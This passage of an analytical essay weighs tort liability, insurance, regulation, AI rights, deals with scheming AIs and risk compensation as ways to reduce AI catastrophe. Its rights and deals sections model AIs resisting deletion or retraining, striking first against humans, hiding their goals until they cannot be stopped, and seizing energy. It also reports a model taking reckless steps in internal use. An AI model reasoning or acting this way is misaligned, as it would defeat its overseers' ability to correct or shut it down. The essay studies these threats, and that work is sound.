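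His proposal would change American law considerably. Courts could award these damages without finding malice or recklessness. Training and deploying advanced AI would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, like keeping wild animals or blasting, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Some of the damages could go into a fund for AI safety. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks, Weil also proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political feasibility, rather than from people who accept the risk but dislike the remedy.

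One objection to the remedy itself is that preventing small accidents may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. Suppose the $6 billion precaution also lowers the chance of a smaller accident by five percentage points, and a court would award $30 billion in punitive damages for that accident. The precaution now saves the developer another $1.5 billion, or $6.5 billion in all, and is worth buying. But if a $500 million patch would prevent the smaller accident just as well without making the catastrophe any less likely, the developer does better to buy the patch and skip the precaution.

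In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might prevent warning shots (small accidents that reveal a larger danger) without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He answers that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. A company would pay little extra for an accident it could have patched in isolation, but a lot for one that only a solution to the underlying problem would have prevented. This is the right principle, but courts would have to estimate that effect, which researchers understand poorly.

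Some dangers may give no warning, and Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with these. If the smaller accident in the numbered example had a 0.1% chance instead of 5%, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, and a developer with $500 billion would be judgment-proof again. An AI that hides its goals until nobody can stop it might cause no accidents that reveal the danger. Weil's proposal is therefore more promising against misuse and clumsy failures than against the deceptive AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

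### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can put more money at stake than a developer owns. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) describes a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to that person. If the law requires $500,000 of cover and the insurer adjusts the premium to the risk, the same reduction lowers the premium by $500.

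Few judgment-proof companies would buy such cover voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. But compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are. In an example from Shavell's 1986 article, an electricity company worth $200 million must insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company gains nothing by training them better. Without insurance, it would risk losing its own $200 million. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard.

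An AI insurer could check whether a developer guards its models against theft and runs the tests it promised. Checking whether a model behaves well only because it recognises those tests would be much harder. The insurer might then lower premiums for good procedures without accounting for the most important risk.

The insurance industry also has limited money. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, while many AI startups, on 2025 figures, could not. If the developer in the example added $20 billion of cover to its own $500 billion, and its premium fully reflected the risk, the precaution would save it $5.2 billion, so it would still decline to spend the $6 billion the precaution costs.

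Trout had expected the main problem to be judgment-proofness, meaning that developers could not pay for all the damage they might cause, but he concludes that the race for market share probably distorts their decisions more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. He still sees a use for insurance, because an insurer would not share in the profits from winning market share and could insist on minimum precautions from every developer. His preferred law would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, that would cover a few large developers against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The law would forbid a developer from meeting its insurance requirement through an insurer that it owns alone.

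### What insurers will cover

Today's market is far from this. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lay in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. New standard wording introduced that January lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. A few specialist insurers sell explicit cover of up to $50 million for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout works for a company that develops a standard for AI agents, and several of his co-authors work for insurers, so they have an interest in a larger market, though their account of the present one is unflattering.

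Insurers particularly fear one fault that produces thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin in those models. The exclusion may protect insurers, but it removes frontier developers' mistakes from many policies that would otherwise price them.

They think private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, but that one costing more than roughly $50 billion would be almost uninsurable without the state. They accept that nobody can insure against extinction. They hope that insuring lesser disasters with similar causes would also reduce the existential risk, but that hope depends on the same uncertain link as Weil's damages.

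One proposal for covering larger losses is modeled on American nuclear power. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop. Because operators share the cost of one another's accidents, each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. A similar scheme could give AI developers the same reason. Investors could cover a little more through catastrophe bonds, losing their money if a specified disaster happens, but such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

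Insurance and punitive damages may also conflict. Weil wants to expand punitive damages, while some scholars would limit or ban them because insurers can more easily cover a more predictable liability. If a legislature adopted both the insurance and the punitive damages in Weil's plan, the damages might discourage insurers from offering coverage.

### Audits, disclosure and the power to block a release

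Audits and disclosure influence a developer because customers can then avoid a risky product, insurers can charge more for it, and victims can use the records in court. But an auditor with no stake in the result has little to lose by being lenient. By some estimates, Britain alone has more than 500 firms that offer to check AI systems, and few if any have national accreditation. Trout and colleagues think insurers would choose better auditors, because insurers pay when an audit misses a problem.

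Liability can make companies more secretive. After an accident, a company may turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers and hide its investigators' findings because they could be evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues say this already happens in cyber insurance. They recommend mandatory reporting of severe incidents and an anonymous database for other mistakes, like the one used in American aviation.

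Disclosure rules allow a company to describe a danger and create it anyway. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that disclosure was no longer enough. Anthropic had earlier supported transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Amodei's experience with the company's own rules had also made him wary of fixed lists of requirements, under which companies can spend 95% of their effort on things that hardly matter and miss some of the biggest risks. But he thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find serious flaws in software, has made the danger clear enough for binding rules.

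Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

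The power to block a release works even on a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. If a release is worth $50 billion and the regulator will not allow it without a $6 billion precaution, the developer takes the precaution. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require. Shavell points out that safety rules do not charge companies for the harm that remains after they comply, so a company that has met the rules has little reason to do more or to drop a dangerous product. A model kept off the market can also still do damage inside the company that built it. Testing for loss of control and automated research would help only if it happened early enough. Amodei himself thinks AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter measures may then be necessary.

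Lawyers disagree about whether regulation or liability should take the lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should lead because it deals directly with the risk a developer imposes on others. Liability can give a company a reason to address dangers that regulators have overlooked, but regulators can act before a harm so severe that nobody would be left to sue. Acting beforehand matters more for existential risk, so liability seems better suited to supporting regulation than to replacing it.

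### Making caution cheaper

A developer will also take more care if care costs less. In the original example, the law could make the developer liable for more than $100 billion beyond what it can pay now. Research that cut the cost of the precaution from $6 billion to $4 billion would have the same effect without a new law, as would a $2 billion subsidy.

Subsidies suit safety research because one company bears the cost and its competitors can use the results. If a project costs $1 billion but is worth only $600 million to the company that runs it, a $500 million grant makes it worthwhile, and everyone else benefits as well. But subsidies are hard to direct to work that companies would not do anyway. Trout observes that developers already have good reason to stop chatbots from inventing facts, because customers notice, but they have no such commercial reason to prevent rare catastrophes.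 As evidence that developers neglect these risks, he cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI. A general "safety" grant might therefore fund product improvements instead. Grants also do not make racing any less profitable.

Alignment research lowers the alignment tax when it finds a method that requires less money or time, or reduces performance less. Suppose ten developers each build one powerful system, and each system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer uses no alignment method. Method A cuts this chance to 1%, but it slows development so much that only one developer uses it. Method B cuts the chance only to 4%, but its alignment tax is low and nine developers use it. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 87% with method A and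 45% with method B.

The less reliable method does more good because more developers use it. It still can't guarantee safety, because each developer who uses it has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the one who refuses has a 20% chance. A method that is easy to adopt can also appear safer than it is. In Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques, several of the easiest to adopt had the most weaknesses in common, so wide adoption could leave many developers exposed to the same failure.

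Cheaper safety methods also make liability and regulation more effective. American courts often judge negligence by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. A developer might convincingly defend refusing to spend $6 billion on an uncertain method, but not $6 million on a proven one. Regulators can also require an inexpensive method without driving companies out of business.

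### Foreign rivals and powerful incumbents

Opponents of strict rules often say that such rules would only help foreign competitors, because Chinese companies that don't have to pay for insurance, tests and precautions may overtake American companies that do. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that a developer that pushes the frontier forward may lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, and that courts cannot sensibly make it pay for the accidents those rivals then cause.

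Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with common safety rules. Its members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to other countries until joining became more attractive than staying out. This could protect careful companies from some of their competitors. But China, the rival that worries opponents most, might never join, and it might respond to the embargo by speeding up its own AI development.

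How much a rule helps rivals also depends on how much it slows the companies that obey it. A two-week safety test gives away far less of a lead than a year's pause. Foreign companies can also adopt cheap alignment methods out of self-interest, without a treaty or an inspector. For that to happen, the inventors have to publish the methods, and the methods must not depend on secrets that would help a rival in other ways.

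Critics of licensing also fear capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A large company can easily absorb a billion-dollar compliance programme that would bankrupt a startup. The companies that know most about frontier AI will also advise the officials who regulate it. One of them is Anthropic, which Amodei runs and which intends to spend substantial money promoting its proposal.

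He takes the general danger seriously, and recalls that companies such as the East India Company once took on state powers. His threshold for computing power would exempt developers of smaller models. The government could block a release only because of the four listed dangers, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise several private organisations to do it and inspect their work. Competition among private testers would make it harder for one company to control them all, but if developers choose their own testers, the most lenient may win the most business.

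Weil's approach leaves incumbents less regulation to capture, because courts award damages after a harm and developers need no licence beforehand. But compulsory insurance brings the problem back. Shavell warns that a minimum asset requirement can exclude companies that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst case. An insurance requirement similarly excludes a startup that cannot afford the premium. Trout's mutual insurer would belong to the large developers, which could overcharge new competitors or refuse to cover them. If a government made this insurer's cover compulsory, it would therefore have to supervise the insurer's prices and admissions as well as its safety standards.

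## The case for changing the AI systems' own incentives

Liability and regulation can make a developer more careful, but they give an AI system that already has the wrong goals no reason to behave well. Some lawyers, philosophers and safety researchers want to give such a system reasons of its own. If it can achieve much of its goals through trade or payment, it has less to gain from deceiving or attacking people. The idea assumes only that AIs pursue goals and respond to whatever helps or hinders them, not that they are conscious or deserve anything.

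### Why both sides would strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case. It considers AIs that are partly misaligned, can plan strategically, and are roughly as capable as people, so they might win a conflict with humanity but can't count on it.

Under present law, a company owns its AI and everything the AI earns. If the AI's goals overlap 40% with the company's and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the company benefits from replacing it. An AI can't pursue its goals after deletion or retraining, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too.

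Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players. To attack is to disempower the other side for good, and for humans this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are invented:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

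As in the race between two developers, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

A law against deleting AIs could keep the peace, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose it restrains humans enough that an AI that obeys them gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and humans still prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. For both to be true, the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so a one-sided attack must yield a total of more than 4,000. If it yielded only 3,999, no such law could keep the peace. Humans would also get nothing in return for what they gave up, so the AI would have good reason to doubt that the law would last.

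### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because no court would survive a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. The AI would also need property rights, so that no one could take its earnings, and the right to sue, so that people could not bargain by threatening to destroy it.

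In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, which is tiny compared with 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 bargains each has gained 5,001, and the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

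The AI now does better by trading if humans trade, but it still does better by attacking if humans attack. So there are two stable outcomes, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace requires each side to expect it from the other.

Let *p* be the probability the AI assigns to humans trading, and *V* the total value of trade to the AI. Trading is worth *pV* and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better if *p* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). With 1,667 bargains, the AI would have to be 99.9% sure that humans would trade, so peace would not be stable. With 2,000 bargains it would have to be 50% sure, and with 10,000 less than 4% sure. A stable peace therefore requires trade to be worth much more than an attack, and Salib and Goldstein think it would be, because people and AIs could make billions of bargains.

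They leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would generally just require more bargains. That is true only if the discount is small. If each bargain counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, and an attack yields more. A 0.1% chance after each bargain that trade ends for good has the same effect. Trade beats an attack only if the discount and the chance that trade ends add up to less than about 0.06% per bargain. The model also works only if the relationship is open-ended. If both sides knew which bargain would be the last, neither would have future trade to protect after it, and each would have a reason to strike first.

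Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has made people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. All this evidence comes from humans, who can't copy themselves and were never far more capable than everyone they traded with.

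Companies are unlikely to grant such rights voluntarily, because they now keep everything their AIs produce. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that society would be richer if AIs could choose their work. OpenAI, for example, may not let its best models do research for Anthropic, even if that is where they would be most useful. But owners would lose from the change, so legislators would have to impose it.

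### Barnett's argument from institutions

Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by asking why people live peacefully with one another. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he contrasts his approach with AI control, which tries to stop possibly misaligned AIs from gaining independence. An AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to hide those goals or escape, and legal freedoms would let it pursue them openly. Barnett stresses that his argument rests on the benefit to humans, although he also sees merit in protecting AIs that might suffer.

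People with conflicting goals mostly live together without violence because laws and markets give them more to gain from compromise than from fighting. Barnett thinks this can hold even for very powerful AIs. He expects there to be many AIs with different goals, and conflicts with both AIs and people on each side. He would see a takeover as a failure of institutions, and he thinks building a legal system that most AIs would rather keep than overthrow matters more than perfecting every AI's values.

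This argument depends on AIs remaining divided. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes letting AIs own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they need, and it also relies on many separate systems to check one another. But Salib and Goldstein think the first human-level AI may be the only one that matters for a while, and that millions of copies with identical goals could act as one. Barnett answers that AIs will get better at coordinating only gradually, and that people will have handed over control of most things before AIs can coordinate perfectly. If he is wrong about the order of events, the legal system might face a single bloc that could overthrow it.

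### Paying an AI to come forward

A developer could take the narrower step of offering its own AIs a deal, without waiting for a new legal order. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical company in 2028 whose AIs have taken over its software engineering. Its safety team doesn't know whether the AIs are scheming (secretly working against the company). The company might offer to pay them to admit to scheming and to help make their more dangerous successors safe. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the proposal, explains in *Linkpost* (2025) that AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but weaker schemers might have no better option.

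Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and has a 2% chance of achieving one, so refusing the deal is worth 2 to it. If the company offers a payment worth 5 and the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of receiving it, accepting is worth 3. A later model with a 50% chance of a successful takeover would refuse the same offer. Such deals are therefore most useful early on, when they can still produce warnings and help with later systems.

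Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that bargaining requires a party that wants something, and that it is hard to discuss deals with AIs without treating them as people. Developers also don't know what their models want, if anything. They could offer several kinds of compensation and watch which ones change a model's behaviour, but a model might respond to an offer only because it learned from human writing that people respond to offers.

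### What the AI wants

Deals require the fewest resources when the AI's wants are limited. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that persuading such an AI not to attempt a takeover would take only a tiny fraction of all future resources. For example, an AI that would be 90% satisfied with a thousandth of those resources would rather accept that share than gamble on a takeover with a 50% chance of success. An AI whose satisfaction rises in direct proportion to its resources would demand half of all future resources for giving up the same gamble.

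Long-term trade has almost the opposite requirement. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so the AI always has something better to do than routine work and will pay people to do that work. An AI that is soon satisfied needs less human labour, though it also has less reason to seize anything. Neither approach covers an AI whose goal conflicts directly with human survival, since people have nothing they would be willing to sell it.

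### Whether it can believe us

Humans also have trouble making credible promises to AIs. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that AIs can't easily judge whether people are telling them the truth, because people have so much control over them. A developer can make a false offer as a test, then make a real one in the same words. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to avoid lying to AIs in some situations, so that AIs have reason to believe a promise when it matters.

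*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding long-term promises where possible and choosing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. Such deals can offer an AI an hour of computing time, but not a share of the wealth that AI may create decades later. Barnett doubts that payments are enough without economic rights, since an AI with no right to own property can't be sure of keeping them. Others would have an independent foundation hold the money, so that the AI has to trust the foundation's trustees rather than the company.

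Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before AIs become dangerous. People could still force weak AIs to work for nothing, so giving up that advantage would show that people were serious. But Salib and Goldstein also argue that early rights could be reversed, because people would unite to override those rights if AIs did something frightening enough. This should reassure humans, but an AI could conclude that it might lose its rights because of what another AI did. Making rights harder to revoke would make the promise more believable, but it would also make a mistake harder to correct.

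### Whether people still have something to sell

Trade can continue even if AIs do every job better than people, because of what economists call comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of client work. An accountant who takes an hour and charges $300 saves her $200. An AI could hire people to look after its servers for the same reason, if doing the job itself would take chips away from more valuable work.

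Whether an AI gains by employing people depends partly on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by employing people, but they do need energy. Suppose maintaining a server takes a robot 1 unit of energy and a human worker 3 units, including food and heating. An AI short of energy will use the robot. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

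Comparative advantage also explains why an AI might employ people rather than do all the work itself, but human survival depends most on whether the AI would take the land, energy and machines that people own. For trade to be the better option, human labour would have to be worth more to the AI than what it could gain by taking these, minus what it would lose in the fight.

### As AIs pull further ahead

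War destroys resources, so both sides can gain from a bargain that avoids it. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the original resources to each side, and both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95% and the war would destroy only 2%, war is worth 93.1% to the AI and 4.9% to humans. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but it leaves humans at most 6.9%, so people can lose almost all of their share without a war.

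Even this small effect on incentives disappears once an AI is powerful enough. Salib and Goldstein call an AI "high-power" if it can defeat humanity with almost no loss or risk to itself, or if it no longer gains anything from trade. Rights would not restrain such a system, and they write that "we are dead either way" if the first candidate for rights is already that strong. They don't call their proposal a complete solution, and they allow that a ban on building dangerous AIs until alignment improves might be wise, if it were feasible. They also don't claim to deal with people who misuse AI.

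Rights could also help an AI reach that point by letting it buy computers, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, war is practically certain without rights, so rights can only prevent or delay it. Whether rights reduce the risk depends on how likely war is without them. Suppose war is certain without rights and humans would win half the time, so they have a 50% chance of losing everything. With rights, the chance of war is only 30%, but it comes later and humans always lose. Rights then reduce the risk from 50% to 30%. But if the chance of war without rights were only 40%, the risk would start at 20%, and rights would raise it to 30%. Salib and Goldstein admit that the starting situation might be less hostile than the one they modeled.

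They would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they might have to report how they use their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves and no general right to privacy. Courts could fine AIs because they would have property to lose. Humans could also deter AIs from war with an off switch that works only some of the time, or with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

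*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers an AI that behaves well until it has the resources to turn on people. It proposes letting AIs acquire wealth through a legal entity called an A-corp, and argues that a misaligned AI would gather resources with or without one. If the AI uses an A-corp, the authorities can monitor and confiscate its wealth, and other AIs that profit from trade have a reason to help stop it. *Against Coercion* would give up part of this protection, because it argues that an AI's ownership of its weights and computers should be inalienable. Confiscation also works only while the authorities are strong enough to enforce it, and an AI that hides its intentions would try to wait until they are too weak.

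AIs might also never need to attack. If they own a growing share of the economy, people could gradually lose influence through legal transactions. A ban on political spending would slow this, but governments would still depend on taxes and services from AI-owned businesses. Barnett is less troubled by this prospect than most advocates of AI safety, and in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) he questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. Someone who thinks this should be the main goal can accept much of his argument about conflict and still reject the future he is willing to risk.

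## The case that partial measures can raise the risk

Critics of audits, liability and alignment research mostly complain that these measures do too little, but some philosophers and scientists worry that a partial measure can make things worse even when it works as intended. It might postpone a failure until AI is more dangerous, encourage people to use AI more, or help companies build powerful systems sooner.

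### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, ask whether AI development is "a climb to Armageddon". They imagine a rock climber who is four feet above the ground and certain to fall eventually. She asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

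Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: an AI safety failure will happen. A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
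4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer the argument as a puzzle, and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to choose a premise to reject. They don't apply it to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

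Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. They add that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, whereas a powerful system can do damage at random. AI might also help with safety, but if its powers to protect and to harm are evenly matched, the balance will fluctuate, and one brief shift toward harm could be disastrous.

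Mitigators deny that failures must do more damage as AI becomes more powerful, because they would limit the damage when AI fails. The reply is that undoing damage takes even more precision than preventing it, and deaths can't be undone. Mitigation may also delay some failures until AI is more powerful. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne concede that some measures could both make failure less likely and limit the damage, as handles fixed to a rock face make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does. Such measures might be a good idea even if AI is more powerful when it fails.

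Holists also consider what happens after the first failure. Some expect people to learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one, and others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. Still others argue that preventing a small disaster saves lives even if larger ones are coming anyway. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that their own argument applies again each time AI grows more powerful after a failure, and that the benefits of AI are speculative. They add that preventing the smaller disasters might bring the final catastrophe sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

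They classify holism as a challenge to the comparison premise. But by their own description, holists accept that safeguards make the first failure worse. Holists instead deny the getting-worse premise, that a worse first failure means a worse world.

### Whether an early failure ends the danger

If a safeguard delays failure while AI improves, the comparison premise is probably true of it, and few people would reject the common decency premise. A defender of such a safeguard must therefore reject either the certain failure premise or the getting worse premise. Certain failure is plausible for an event that kills 10,000 people, but much less so for extinction. In their survival stories, Cappelen and colleagues, including Hawthorne, themselves describe several ways humanity could avoid extinction.

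Showing that extinction is uncertain does not defeat this argument, however. The chalk would still be a bad idea if it replaced a certain broken ankle with a 10% chance of death. But withholding the chalk makes sense because a fall from four feet ends the climb, and an early AI disaster might not end AI development.

Suppose that without a safeguard, an early disaster will happen and will have a 20% chance of persuading governments to stop dangerous AI for good. If they don't, the risk of extinction is 10%, so the overall risk is 8%. Now suppose a safeguard prevents the early disaster. If it also halves the later risk, the overall risk falls to 5%. If it cuts the later risk by only a tenth, the overall risk rises to 9%. In general, the safeguard helps if it cuts the later risk by a larger fraction than the chance that an early disaster would have ended the danger. For the climber, that chance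 is 100%, so no imperfect safeguard would help.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne could answer that people should withhold safeguards after the early disaster as well. But that limits AI's power only if developers can't make it more powerful without safeguards. In the comments on *AI safety*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader who works on alignment methods admits that these methods are open to the objection, but observes that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising methods. Another commenter says the paper overlooks the central safety measure, which is to pause or halt. The argument wouldn't apply to a halt, because a halt keeps AI from becoming more powerful and so makes the comparison premise false.

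People can also learn from early failures without letting them become disasters. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In the most serious ones, the model took reckless steps to complete a difficult task. Anthropic adjusted the training several times and believes the final version is greatly improved. Safeguards can limit the damage and still let people learn, as long as they don't hide the failure. People also have to act on what they learn, so *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* recommends political advocacy to help large warning signs lead to effective policy.

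### When people use safer systems more

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. Suppose a company halves the risk of each deployment of an AI system, and its customers then deploy it three times as often. The expected harm is now 1.5 times what it was before (½ × 3).

More generally, suppose a measure multiplies the risk per deployment by *a*, the number of deployments by *b* and the harm from each failure by *c*. It raises the expected harm if *abc* is greater than 1. The harm from each failure may grow because people may trust a safer system with more important work. If *a* is ½ and the harm per failure stays the same, the measure raises the expected harm only if deployments more than double. If each failure also does 50% more harm, it does so if deployments rise by more than a third.

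The total risk of a catastrophe that can occur only once can also rise when each deployment becomes safer but the number of deployments grows. If each of 100 independent deployments has a 0.1% chance of causing it, the total probability is 9.5%. With 300 deployments at 0.05% each, it is 13.9%.

Claude Mythos Preview seems to be a partial example. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released by a significant margin, yet thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire her for harder climbs. As the model proved reliable, Anthropic's staff used it more broadly and often interacted with it less. But it was also far more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic attributes the added risk mainly to those capabilities and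 the uses they make possible. The example shows that risk can rise while alignment improves, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from better alignment.

The best-known evidence for risk compensation is Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety, but writers describe his result differently. *Notes on risk compensation* (trammell, 2024) reports that drivers largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously, while *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes the offset as only partial. *Alignment Backfire* also cites a theory by Wilde that populations keep to a target level of risk, which would make the offset complete. If a safety feature would save 1,000 lives with no change in driving, it still saves 200 with an 80% offset and none with a full offset. It costs lives only if the offset exceeds 100%. Neither description of Peltzman's result supports the claim that safety features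 automatically cost lives.

It is unclear how large the offset would be for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and trammell doesn't claim to know whether the offset is a serious problem. Compensation should be strongest where fear of accidents is the main restraint. A developer already racing as fast as it can has little room to speed up in response to a new safeguard. Tests that reveal a danger may even make people more careful. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that much of what people regard as safety work looks good even where the offset might exceed 100%.

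Users can also respond to unsafe systems by using them less. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that such caution becomes more likely as failures become more damaging, so obviously unreliable AI agents are less worrying than dangerous ones that behave well enough to attract users. Developers therefore have reason to be wary of safeguards that remove only the visible faults. If customers would have refused the faulty system, a superficial repair could lead to thousands of deployments instead of none.

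### Nielsen on alignment and speed

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His main concern is the power that superintelligence gives to anyone who uses it, whether or not the AI obeys people. Such an AI could help someone find a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. An engineered virus is one possibility.

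Aligning one company's AI would not keep this knowledge from everyone else. Armed forces may want fewer restrictions, and others can remove them. Nielsen cites an experiment in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open model much more helpful with pandemic agents. Alignment also makes AI more attractive to customers and more acceptable to governments, which brings in money for further development.

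Nielsen's main example is training on human feedback, which Christiano began to develop in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots and helped it become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. This success helped set off the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces some risks and that safe superintelligence requires it, but he warns against confusing control over an AI with safety from it. He says fire safety takes more than "safe matches" because the world around the matches has to change too.

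Whether a method does more harm than good depends on how much preparation time it takes away and how much risk each lost year adds. Suppose a method lowers the risk of AI takeover by 6 percentage points but brings superintelligence forward by two years. If each lost year adds 2 points to the risk of catastrophic misuse, the method still lowers the total risk by about 2 points. If each lost year adds 4 points, the method raises the total by about 2.

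Nielsen also argues that companies will pay for alignment anyway because it sells, so people who want to reduce the risk should usually work on something else. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, agrees that competition encourages companies to build better alignment tools but sees this as good news. Nielsen's two claims partly undermine each other, because if companies would do the work anyway, one more researcher would do little to improve safety but also little to speed up AI development. His argument is stronger against research that companies would not yet have paid for, which may include early work on human feedback.

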